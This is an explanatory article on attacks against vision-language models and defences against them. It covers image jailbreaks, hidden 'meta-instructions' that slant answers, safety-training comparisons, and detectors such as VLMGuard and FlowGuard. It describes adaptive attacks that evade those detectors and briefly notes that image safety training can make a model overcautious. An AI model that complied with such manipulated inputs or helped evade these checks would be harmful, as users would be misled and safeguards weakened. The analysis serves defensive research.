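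The red team played two kinds of attacker. One was a typical user who asks for harmful content directly, and the other used simple encodings or well-known jailbreaks. Both tried single requests and longer conversations. These scenarios contained no pictures or gradient-optimised inputs, so they were much easier than the attacks researchers later used on the vision models.

On average, the cycle reduced harmful answers to the red team's prompts by 75%. The reduction may be smaller for unfamiliar attacks, because some of the training examples addressed weaknesses the same team had reported.

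Microsoft also compared Phi-3-mini with other small models, including its predecessor Phi-2. The first two columns below come from XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous. The last gives the share of answers with any harmful content when GPT-4 played a user trying to get around the safety training:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful answers under jailbreak |
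|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 13.0% |

Phi-3-mini refused far more harmful requests than Phi-2 but resisted jailbreaks only slightly better. This suggests that a model can learn to refuse plain requests without becoming much harder to jailbreak, though the comparison is rough because the two models differ in more than safety training. Phi-3-mini also wasn't especially good at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, since Llama-3 refused more of the harmful requests and about a tenth as many of the harmless ones.

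Phi-3.5-Vision also received safety training with images, and Microsoft's red team tested it. Rahmatullaev and colleagues jailbroke this model, while Du and colleagues used the earlier Phi-3-Vision. Results for one may not hold exactly for the other.

### LLaVA's borrowed refusals

LLaVA's developers had no separate stage for teaching it to refuse, so versions of LLaVA can have quite different levels of protection, depending on the language model they use. Qi and colleagues chose a version built on Llama-2-Chat partly because they considered Llama-2-Chat's training the closest to that of GPT-4 and Claude.

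LLaVA's weakness is less obvious when requests contain only text. When Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the XSTest requests this way, it refused 73.5% of the harmful ones and 9% of the harmless ones. In another group's test, Phi-3-mini refused 75% of the harmful requests and 23.2% of the harmless ones. The two groups may have counted refusals differently, but Phi-3-mini does not appear much safer on XSTest.

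With pictures, the gap is clear. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* scores several models from 0 to 10 on two public tests and one of Microsoft's own, where a higher score is safer:

| Model | VLGuard | RTVLM | Microsoft's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 9.10 | 5.44 | 8.16 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision without safety data | 4.66 | 3.56 | 7.06 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 5.62 | 3.86 | 5.44 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8.33 | 4.78 | 7.27 |
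| GPT-4V | 8.90 | 6.81 | 8.55 |

Without its safety data, Phi-3.5-Vision scored slightly below LLaVA-1.6 on both public tests, so most of its advantage on them seems to come from safety training rather than a better basic design. With that training, it scored above GPT-4V on VLGuard but below it on the other two tests. Microsoft designed its image data around kinds of harm found in public and internal safety tests, so these scores may overstate how safe Phi-3.5-Vision is compared with models whose developers prepared for other things.

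### Are they fair stand-ins?

Tests on LLaVA are a poor guide to how often a well-protected system answers harmful requests. LLaVA's developers never trained it to refuse harmful pictures, so its failures with them mostly show what happens without that training. The tests are a better guide to how images influence language models, because many newer models still connect an image encoder to a language model in the same basic way.

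Phi-3.5-Vision is a fairer test of safety training. It handled ordinary harmful requests almost as safely as GPT-4V, but in Rahmatullaev and colleagues' experiment, an optimised image still made 93.4% of its replies unsafe. Good scores on ordinary safety tests are therefore weak evidence that a model could withstand an attacker who has its weights.

GPT or Claude might fail in the same way if their weights leaked. Zhang and colleagues observe that little of the research on training models to resist adversarial inputs has reached production models, partly because such training tends to make models less capable. But developers of closed models may have taken measures that they haven't published, and Phi-3.5-Vision is much smaller than their best models. Finding out would require someone with access to the weights, such as the developer or an evaluator working with it, to run the same attack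 and publish the result.

Strong safety training and secret weights protect a model in separate ways. A closed model could be just as fragile as Phi-3.5-Vision but safer in practice because attackers can't compute its gradients.

### A model and a deployed service

A chatbot service contains more than its model. It may resize or compress an uploaded picture, check the request, check the answer, and watch for accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. Tests on downloaded models usually leave all of this out. For a single attempt at a jailbreak, the chance of success is

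$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{input passes}) \times P(\text{model complies} \mid \text{input passes}) \times P(\text{answer passes} \mid \text{model complies})$$

where the last factor also assumes that the input has passed. Suppose a picture makes the bare model comply 90% of the time, the input filter misses 40% of such attempts, and the output filter misses half of the harmful answers. The service then fails in 18% of attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show how a result on a bare model can greatly overstate the risk from a service that uses the same model. An attacker who can keep trying will do better than 18%, which is why monitoring accounts matters too.

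For a meta-instruction, the last factor is close to 1, because an optimistic description of a share price contains nothing for a harm filter to catch. The account also belongs to an innocent user. Leaving out those safeguards therefore distorts the results less for meta-instructions than for jailbreaks. Image processing could still make a large difference, because it can destroy a carefully computed pattern of small changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest unknown image processing as one possible reason their pictures had so little effect on GPT-4o.

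People sometimes use the model without any filters around it. Microsoft ran a compressed version of Phi-3-mini on an iPhone with no internet connection, so no online service could filter what the user asked or what the model answered. Qi and colleagues note that filters protect an online service, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Microsoft advises developers who build on Phi-3 to consider adding safety classifiers for inputs or outputs, but it can't make them do so, and a user who wants harmful answers has no reason to add them.

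### Testing open and closed models side by side

Side-by-side tests show that open models vary too much to represent closed ones as a group. In *MMJailBench*, GPT-5 was the hardest model to jailbreak and the open model GLM-4.6V the easiest, but the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B was harder to jailbreak than Gemini 3 Flash. Testing only GLM-4.6V would greatly overstate how vulnerable most of the other models are, while a study limited to Qwen3-VL-8B would not show how badly an open model can fail.

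From these comparisons, an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal from GPT-5 came from the model's training or from a separate filter. Its low attack success rate is good evidence of what a user of the service would experience, but much weaker evidence of how the model would behave without its surrounding safeguards. Tests on LLaVA and Phi-3 measure how those models behave without such safeguards.

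The tests also have to use attacks that work without a closed model's weights. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone and colleagues first made equal numbers of attacks on each open model, then concentrated on the four whose attacks transferred best, three Qwen models and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Attacks made on these four make up about 80% of the collection. The collection is therefore a demanding test for closed models but a skewed sample of attacks in general, and it provides little evidence of what would happen if an attacker could optimise against the closed models directly.

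Researchers could already make a fairer comparison by testing one open model, such as a Qwen model, both alone and inside a realistic service, with the same pictures and the same judge. They could add image compression, an input filter and an output filter one at a time and measure how much each reduced the attack's success rate. Providers could run the opposite test on their own systems by switching off one safeguard at a time.

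## How well can the attacks be detected or blocked?

Simple defences block many attacks that weren't designed to get past them, and the best detectors recognise most malicious inputs in tests. Both do worse against an attacker who knows how the defence works. False alarms are also a bigger problem in real use than in tests, because nearly everything people show a chatbot is harmless.

### Cleaning the picture

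A hidden perturbation is a precise pattern of small changes, so a service can try to destroy it by altering every picture slightly before the model processes it. JPEG compression does this with little computation. It splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less exactly. People hardly notice the lost detail, but compression can remove much of a perturbation.

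Zhang and colleagues tested JPEG compression and two other cleaning methods on MiniGPT-4. One adds random (Gaussian) noise. The other, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. They tried each method on hidden perturbations and on visible patches, a technique from Bailey and colleagues that confines the changes to one conspicuous area. These are the shares of answers with the intended tone:

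| Attack | No cleaning | JPEG | Gaussian noise | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, positive | 44% | 23% | 66% | 23% |
| Hidden, negative | 33% | 10% | 32% | 11% |
| Visible patch, positive | 54% | 52% | 55% | 25% |
| Visible patch, negative | 33% | 26% | 32% | 18% |

With unaltered pictures, 18% of answers were positive and 16% were negative. JPEG compression and DiffPure therefore removed about four fifths of the hidden attack's effect on positive answers and all of its effect on negative ones.

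Zhang and colleagues' table contradicts their claims that Gaussian noise gave similar results and that all three methods block the attack. After adding noise, they measured 66% positive answers, more than with no cleaning, and the negative answers barely changed. One misprint couldn't explain both figures, so the table gives no reason to think that noise works.

They also write that the patch improves the attack against every defence. This is clearly true for JPEG compression, where the patch kept 52% of answers positive. But with DiffPure, the share of positive answers was only seven points higher than with an unaltered picture, and the share of negative answers only two points higher. The patch is also visible, so it is of little use to someone who wants a planted share-price chart to look normal.

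The patch is a fairly weak test of these defences. An attacker who knows how a service cleans images can design the perturbation to survive the cleaning. Zhang and colleagues point this out but leave such a hidden attack to future work. The same caution applies to Qi and colleagues' finding that a diffusion model removed much of the effect of their jailbreak images.

Cleaning can also damage harmless pictures. DiffPure relies on a picture resembling those its diffusion model was trained on, so a model trained on photographs might distort the numbers on a chart. Zhang and colleagues give no results for cleaning unaltered pictures. After JPEG compression, the rate of negative answers fell below that for unaltered pictures, so compression itself may change the tone of answers.

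### Comparing a picture with edited copies

A service can also check a picture for tampering without altering it. An image encoder should produce similar vectors for a photograph and its mirrored or slightly blurred copy. A computed perturbation is more fragile, so the same edits may change an adversarial image's vectors more.

Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pictures and their edited versions, averaged over six kinds of edit. On MiniGPT-4, the similarity was 0.86 for unaltered pictures and 0.61 for pictures with meta-instructions. On InstructBLIP, it was 0.50 and 0.31. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.15, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

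A detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a random malicious input a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. If the similarities on LLaVA roughly follow bell curves, the AUROC of this test would be

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.452 - 0.396}{\sqrt{0.174^2 + 0.153^2}}\right) \approx 60\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is too close to chance to be useful.

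### Blanking out a few visual tokens

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, found that an attack can depend on a small part of the image. They took an adversarial image that made Qwen2-VL output a fixed sentence and replaced a few neighbouring visual tokens at a time with zeros, moving along the whole sequence. At most positions the attack worked as before, but in a few narrow ranges its success rate fell sharply.

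Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, tries to find the important tokens in every incoming picture. If e_j is a visual token and h₁ is the model's last hidden state before it produces the first word, the token's score is

$$s_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert_2 \right\rVert_2$$

A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the size of the hidden state. The method sets the highest-scoring tokens to zero and then lets the model answer. A seemingly simpler method, measuring each token's effect on the probability of the first word, fails when the attacker's reply starts with the same word as a normal one, such as "I", because that word then reveals little about the attack.

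Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that the method reduced attack success to nearly zero with little loss of ordinary ability. They tested it on forced outputs, leaked text and jailbreaks, but not on meta-instructions. Those could be harder to block because a slanted answer about a chart still depends on the chart, so the most influential tokens may be the ones that show the prices. An attacker who knew about the method could also try to spread the effect over more tokens.

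### How VLMGuard works

Other defences examine the vectors inside the model. Du and colleagues designed VLMGuard to learn from the prompts that a deployed model receives, without needing people to label each one as harmless or malicious. A prompt here means a picture together with its text. The method has five steps:

1. Run each prompt through the VLM and record the vector f_i of its last token at one chosen layer.
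2. Subtract the average vector μ, then use singular value decomposition to find the directions v₁ to v_k along which the vectors vary most.
3. Score each prompt by how far it lies from the average along these directions.
4. Put prompts that score above a threshold in a provisional malicious group, and the rest in a provisional harmless group.
5. Train a small neural network to tell the two groups apart, and use its output to judge new prompts.

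The score in the third step is

$$\kappa_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \left\langle f_i - \mu,\; v_j \right\rangle^2$$

where λ_j is larger for directions with more variation. The score assumes that malicious prompts are rare and unusual. Suppose that 99 harmless prompts lie at 0 along the main direction and one malicious prompt lies at 10. The average is 0.1, so the squared distance is 0.01 for each harmless prompt and 98 for the malicious one.

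Real prompts also differ in length, wording and subject, and the main directions may reflect those differences instead. In the 2026 version of the paper, Du and colleagues prove that the first direction mostly lines up with the difference between malicious and harmless prompts if

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^2 \ge 2\sigma^2$$

Here π is the share of malicious prompts, Δ is the distance between the two groups' average vectors, and σ² is the largest variance within the groups along any direction. If 0.5% of prompts are malicious, Δ must be at least 20 times σ. The method can work without meeting this condition, partly because it uses several directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, the first ten directions captured at least 80% of the squared distance between the two averages.

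The provisional groups can contain many mistakes. In one test, six of the 1,281 unlabelled prompts were malicious. The fourth step put 20 prompts in the malicious group, but only five of them belonged there. The neural network trained on these groups still reached an AUROC of 91.95%, and it generally did better than using the score κ directly.

VLMGuard still uses some labelled data. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. That is a small number, but far more than the six malicious prompts in that test's unlabelled data.

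### Scores for meta-instructions and jailbreaks

In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues trained VLMGuard on 800 prompts, of which 1% carried a meta-instruction, and compared it with eight other methods. The strongest of these on average was perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds its input. The table gives AUROC:

| Attack | VLMGuard, LLaVA | Perplexity, LLaVA | VLMGuard, Phi-3 | Perplexity, Phi-3 |
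|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 94.27% | 71.82% | 94.31% | 89.89% |
| Politics | 88.24% | 79.27% | 92.20% | 84.62% |
| Formality | 90.29% | 62.34% | 98.75% | 87.13% |
| Spam and links | 96.21% | 92.36% | 93.04% | 89.94% |
| Sentiment | 95.38% | 92.52% | 81.28% | 88.08% |
| Average for meta-instructions | 92.87% | 79.66% | 92.11% | 87.93% |
| Jailbreak | 94.27% | 69.31% | 95.74% | 93.46% |

VLMGuard scored highest in every case except sentiment on Phi-3, where perplexity scored almost seven points higher. That exception matters because users are least likely to notice a meta-instruction that changes tone. VLMGuard's five Phi-3 scores average 91.92%, below the reported 92.11%.

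Asking a capable model to detect the attack worked poorly. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-4V how likely each picture was to contain adversarial noise, its average AUROC was 59.46% on the images made for LLaVA and 77.55% on those made for Phi-3.

Du and colleagues suggest that meta-instructions are harder to detect than jailbreaks because only the picture is malicious, while a jailbreak also includes a harmful written request. This is plausible, but VLMGuard's scores on LLaVA are weak evidence for it, because the gap between 92.87% for meta-instructions and 94.27% for jailbreaks is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Two other detectors' scores on LLaVA are better evidence. GradSafe, which examines a model's gradients, scored 65.17% for meta-instructions and 91.09% for jailbreaks. JailGuard, which compares answers to altered copies of the input, scored 66.56% and 88.49%.

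The jailbreak test also made detection unnecessarily easy. It paired harmless questions with unaltered pictures and harmful questions with adversarial pictures, so a detector could succeed by recognising only the harmful text. Testing all four combinations of question and picture would show how much detection depends on the picture.

The meta-instruction test of VLMGuard used only five held-out pictures, with 20 questions each. Repeating the training five times shows how stable the method is on those pictures, but gives little evidence of how well it would work on others. The harmless pictures were also unaltered, so VLMGuard may have partly learned to detect noise. If so, it might raise false alarms on very grainy photographs or badly compressed screenshots.

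Fainter perturbations were somewhat harder to detect. For sentiment on LLaVA, the AUROC fell from 95.38% at a perturbation limit of 32/255 to 92.00% at 16/255 and 91.27% at 8/255. Fainter perturbations also make the image look more natural, but they usually have a weaker effect on the model's answers.

VLMGuard generalised to another kind of attack. When Du and colleagues trained it only on meta-instructions that changed the language of the answers, it scored 91.74% on jailbreaks.

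### The 2026 version

In the 2026 version, Du and colleagues tested VLMGuard on three combinations of public collections and made 0.5% of the unlabelled training prompts malicious. They also asked GPT-5.4 to rate how likely each prompt was to cause a harmful answer:

| Test data | VLMGuard, LLaVA-1.6 | VLMGuard, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV and GPT4V-Caption | 96.58% | 98.06% | 94.18% |
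| VLGuard and MLLMGuard | 91.94% | 94.37% | 86.41% |
| VLGuard and MSSBench | 90.47% | 91.95% | 87.62% |
| Average | 93.00% | 94.79% | 89.40% |

On the hardest of the three tests, VLMGuard's score rose to 97.48% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. VLMGuard learned from unlabelled prompts and the 100 labelled ones, while GPT-5.4 had no examples from these collections. VLMGuard's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore shows the value of fitting a detector to the expected data, more than any general superiority.

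In the first test, the harmless and malicious prompts came from different collections, so a detector could also learn to tell the collections apart. Du and colleagues therefore tested VLMGuard on a single collection, VLGuard, which contains both kinds. The AUROC with the smaller Qwen model was still 91.06%, so VLMGuard was not relying only on the prompts' source.

The new tests also changed what counts as malicious. The 2024 version looked for tampered pictures, including those that innocent users gave the model. The 2026 version mostly looks for requests that a model should refuse. In the paper's examples, a request for financial advice about an advertisement scored much higher than a request to describe it. A user who asks whether to buy a share based on its price chart might therefore set off the detector even if nobody had altered the chart. The new scores are weak evidence of how well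 VLMGuard would detect a chart with a hidden optimistic slant.

VLMGuard needs a model's internal vectors, but it can still protect a closed model. Du and colleagues suggest running each prompt through a small open model first and sending it to the closed model only if the detector classifies it as harmless. This makes sense for harmful requests, which any capable model can recognise. It may fail for optimised pictures, because most transfer poorly between models. A perturbation made for one model might leave the screening model's vectors almost unchanged.

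### FlowGuard and VLMShield

Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, introduced FlowGuard, which learns only from harmless prompts. It runs the model three times, once with the question alone, once with the picture and a neutral request to describe it, and once with both. Each run gives a probability distribution for the first token of the answer. If these are P_t, P_v and P_mm, FlowGuard calculates four numbers:

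$$U_v = D_{KL}(P_{mm} \,\Vert\, P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{KL}(P_{mm} \,\Vert\, P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - JSD(P_t \,\Vert\, P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

D_KL and JSD measure how much two distributions differ, and the entropy H measures uncertainty. The first two numbers measure how much the combined result differs from the result for the question or the picture alone, and R measures how well the question and the picture agree. S is positive when the question and the picture together make the model more certain, as they usually do for harmless prompts. FlowGuard learns the normal range of these numbers from 10,000 ordinary questions about pictures and flags prompts that fall outside it.

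Yeon and colleagues compared FlowGuard with other defences on LLaVA-1.5. CIDER and MirrorCheck look for differences between a picture and a cleaned or regenerated version of it. Llama Guard 4 classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, and ECSO checks the model's answer and replaces it if it is unsafe. The first three columns give attack success rates, for Qi and colleagues' optimised picture, for Gong and colleagues' written requests and for Wang, Ji and colleagues' combination of picture and text. The last two give accuracy on harmless questions, so higher is better:

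| Defence | Optimised picture | Request in picture | Picture and text | Low-quality photos | Sensitive-sounding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% | 56.2% | 82.1% |
| CIDER | 11.2% | 15.6% | 21.8% | 35.2% | 76.8% |
| MirrorCheck | 12.5% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 38.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.5% | 4.1% | 11.5% | 55.1% | 74.8% |
| ECSO | 6.7% | 9.8% | 12.4% | 51.2% | 78.1% |
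| FlowGuard | 6.1% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |

The last two columns show how each defence affects performance on low-quality photographs and on harmless questions that sound sensitive. On the photographs, CIDER reduces the model's accuracy by 37% and MirrorCheck by 32%, which Yeon and colleagues attribute to errors in the reconstructed pictures. Llama Guard 4 hardly affects results on the photographs but lowers the score on the questions by seven points, because it blocks some of them. FlowGuard lowers both scores by about two and a half points. Its false-alarm rate is 2.4%, compared with 11.2% for a detector based on perplexity.

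FlowGuard might still miss a meta-instruction. It normally examines only the first token, and an optimistic answer and a balanced one can both begin with "The". The altered picture is also present in two of the three runs, so it may slant both in the same way and leave no disagreement to detect. A meta-instruction that changes the language of the answer should be easier to detect because it affects the first word.

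Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) took a more conventional approach in *VLMShield* by training a classifier on labelled examples. VLMShield uses CLIP to turn the text and the picture into one vector each, then feeds the joined vectors to a small neural network. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens of text at a time, so VLMShield splits longer texts into overlapping pieces and averages their vectors, giving more weight to pieces that resemble the rest.

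On LLaVA-1.5, VLMShield missed between 0% and 2.13% of malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate was 0% on new examples from its training collections and 3.67% on one of two other collections. The 0% false-alarm rate probably makes the task look easier than it is, because the harmless and malicious training examples came from different collections.

Qi, Tang and colleagues also tested VLMGuard, which missed 9% to 23% of the malicious prompts and flagged 3% to 5% of the harmless ones, roughly as one would expect from VLMGuard's own paper. However, VLMShield learned from thousands of labelled attacks, which the services VLMGuard was built for don't have.

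*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes another detector, which compares prompts with 300 harmless and 300 malicious examples. The paper reports that the method remains effective on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat. The tests on these models used written requests and generated pictures, so they show little about how well the method detects hidden perturbations.

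### Why the rankings disagree

Each of these papers finds its own method best overall, and they disagree about the others. In the table above, CIDER and MirrorCheck stop most attacks. But when Du and colleagues tested them on LLaVA, their average AUROCs were only 59.99% and 54.80%, barely better than chance. Qi, Tang and colleagues found that CIDER missed 40% of Gong and colleagues' written requests, while Yeon and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 15.6%.

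Some of the difference in results comes from what the researchers counted. Qi, Tang and colleagues counted every malicious prompt that got past the defence, while Yeon and colleagues counted only those that also produced a harmful answer. The attacks tested also differ. CIDER looks for the effects of removing noise, so it can detect little in an ordinary photograph paired with a harmful question, and the 2026 tests of VLMGuard contain many such prompts. A ranking from one paper is therefore a poor guide to which defence would work best against another attack.

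### Attackers who know the defence

A fair test of a defence should include adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get round it. Du and colleagues tried three such attacks against VLMGuard on Qwen2.5-VL.

In the first, they reworded each malicious request many times and kept the versions that the detector scored as least suspicious. VLMGuard still gave these an average score of 0.89, compared with 0.64 and 0.63 for two other detectors. But scores from different detectors aren't on a common scale, and an average doesn't show how many of the requests would have escaped detection.

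In the second test, the researchers moved the written request into the image. VLMGuard's AUROC was 95.65%, up from 91.95% without an attack, while competing detectors scored about 60%. However, the researchers converted only the malicious prompts, so VLMGuard may have reacted to the unusual format. If so, it could also flag a harmless scanned letter.

The third attack was the strongest. The attacker had full access to VLMGuard and optimised the picture, within 16/255, to make the prompt look harmless. VLMGuard's AUROC fell to 82.36%, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 8% to 18%. The two rival detectors fell to around chance. This test may understate the danger, because the search ran for only 20 steps, while the same group had used thousands to make its meta-instruction images. But the attacker aimed only to fool the detector, and a real attacker would also need the picture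 to keep its effect on the model.

Yeon and colleagues tested attacks designed to jailbreak the model and evade FlowGuard at the same time. They added a penalty to the jailbreak search that favoured pictures with normal FlowGuard numbers. FlowGuard's AUROC, normally 94.2%, stayed at 78% or above until the penalty became so strong that the jailbreak stopped working. In another test, they made the picture and the text push the model towards the same opening words, hoping the two would appear to agree. This attack succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% with FlowGuard.

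Qi, Tang and colleagues multiplied the share of attacks that got past VLMShield by the share of those that still produced a harmful answer. In their introduction they give 1.41% as the highest result, but their tables contain higher ones. Attacks on the picture and text together reached 2.06%. Burying a harmful request in a very long harmless text reached

$$8.73\% \times 43.8\% \approx 3.82\%$$

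That is still low. The long text got past the detector more often, but it also confused the model meant to carry out the request.

These results suggest that evading a good detector makes a jailbreak weaker. That may not hold for meta-instructions, which none of these adaptive tests used. A hidden slant requires a smaller change in the model's behaviour than a harmful answer does, so an attacker may find it easier to produce the slant while also evading the detector.

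### Sturdier encoders and safety training

Developers can also change the model itself. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attack a network and train it to give the right output anyway. If w stands for the network's weights, the aim is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{|\delta_j| \le \varepsilon} L(w;\; x + \delta,\; y) \right]$$

The inner part finds the change δ to a picture x that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The training does not guarantee protection against changes larger than the chosen ε. It also takes a lot of compute, because every training step includes its own attack.

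Developers can train only a VLM's image encoder this way and leave the language model unchanged. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, an encoder trained this way reduced unsafe answers to optimised pictures by about a quarter, which is useful but far from a solution. The training should also help against meta-instructions, since it makes the picture's vectors harder to manipulate whatever the attacker's aim.

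The main drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which it significantly reduced the accuracy of encoders that learn by comparing examples, as CLIP does, even on CIFAR, a simple test with tiny photographs. An encoder trained to ignore small changes may also miss small details that matter, such as a decimal point on a price chart.

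Safety training with images works well against requests written in images, but Lee and colleagues found that it can make a model overcautious. The jailbreak of Phi-3.5-Vision showed that such training does little against optimised images. It also doesn't train a model to reject an optimistic answer about a share price.

Developers could instead train the whole model on meta-instruction images paired with balanced answers, but making the images would take a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues needed three GPU-hours to make and test one image for LLaVA. At that rate, 1,000 images would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, and the developer would need new ones as the model changed.

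### How often is an alarm right?

AUROC compares one malicious prompt with one harmless prompt, but a real service receives far more harmless ones. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts are malicious, and that a detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 500 are malicious and the detector catches 450. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless prompts. The probability that an alarm is right is

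$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.005}{0.90 \times 0.005 + 0.05 \times 0.995} \approx 8\%$$

so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false.

Du and colleagues report how many malicious prompts VLMGuard catches at different false-alarm rates, using Qwen2.5-VL and the combination of VLGuard and MLLMGuard. Applied to the same 100,000 prompts, their figures give:

| False-alarm rate | Malicious prompts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
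|---|---|---|---|
| 10.84% | 475 of 500 (95%) | 10,786 | 4% |
| 1% | about 373 of 500 (74.5%) | 995 | 27% |
| 0.1% | about 166 of 500 (33.3%) | about 100 | 63% |

Despite its AUROC of 94.37%, the detector would have to miss two thirds of the attacks for most of its alarms to be right. The other detectors have the same problem. Even if FlowGuard caught every malicious prompt, its false-alarm rate of 2.4% would mean that only about 17% of its alarms were right. These figures assume that 0.5% of prompts are malicious. The true share is uncertain and probably differs between services, and a lower share would make the figures worse.

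A second check on flagged prompts can remove most false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examined the 5,425 prompts flagged in the first example, it would flag 405 malicious and about 249 harmless ones, so 62% of the remaining flagged prompts would be malicious. Together, the two detectors would catch 81% of the attacks. These figures assume that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both react to the same unusual pictures.

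Du and colleagues recommend using VLMGuard's output to warn human reviewers and recording each decision, instead of silently blocking prompts. But at the rates in the first example, a service that receives ten million prompts a day would raise more than 500,000 alarms each day, far too many for people to check.

How a service should respond to an alarm also depends on the attack. Refusing makes sense when a user has typed a harmful request. With a meta-instruction, the user who triggers the alarm is the victim and may only be asking how a stock has performed. The service could compress the image to clean it, answer from that copy, and warn the user that someone may have altered the original. After a false alarm, the user would then still get an answer, though from a slightly lower-quality image.
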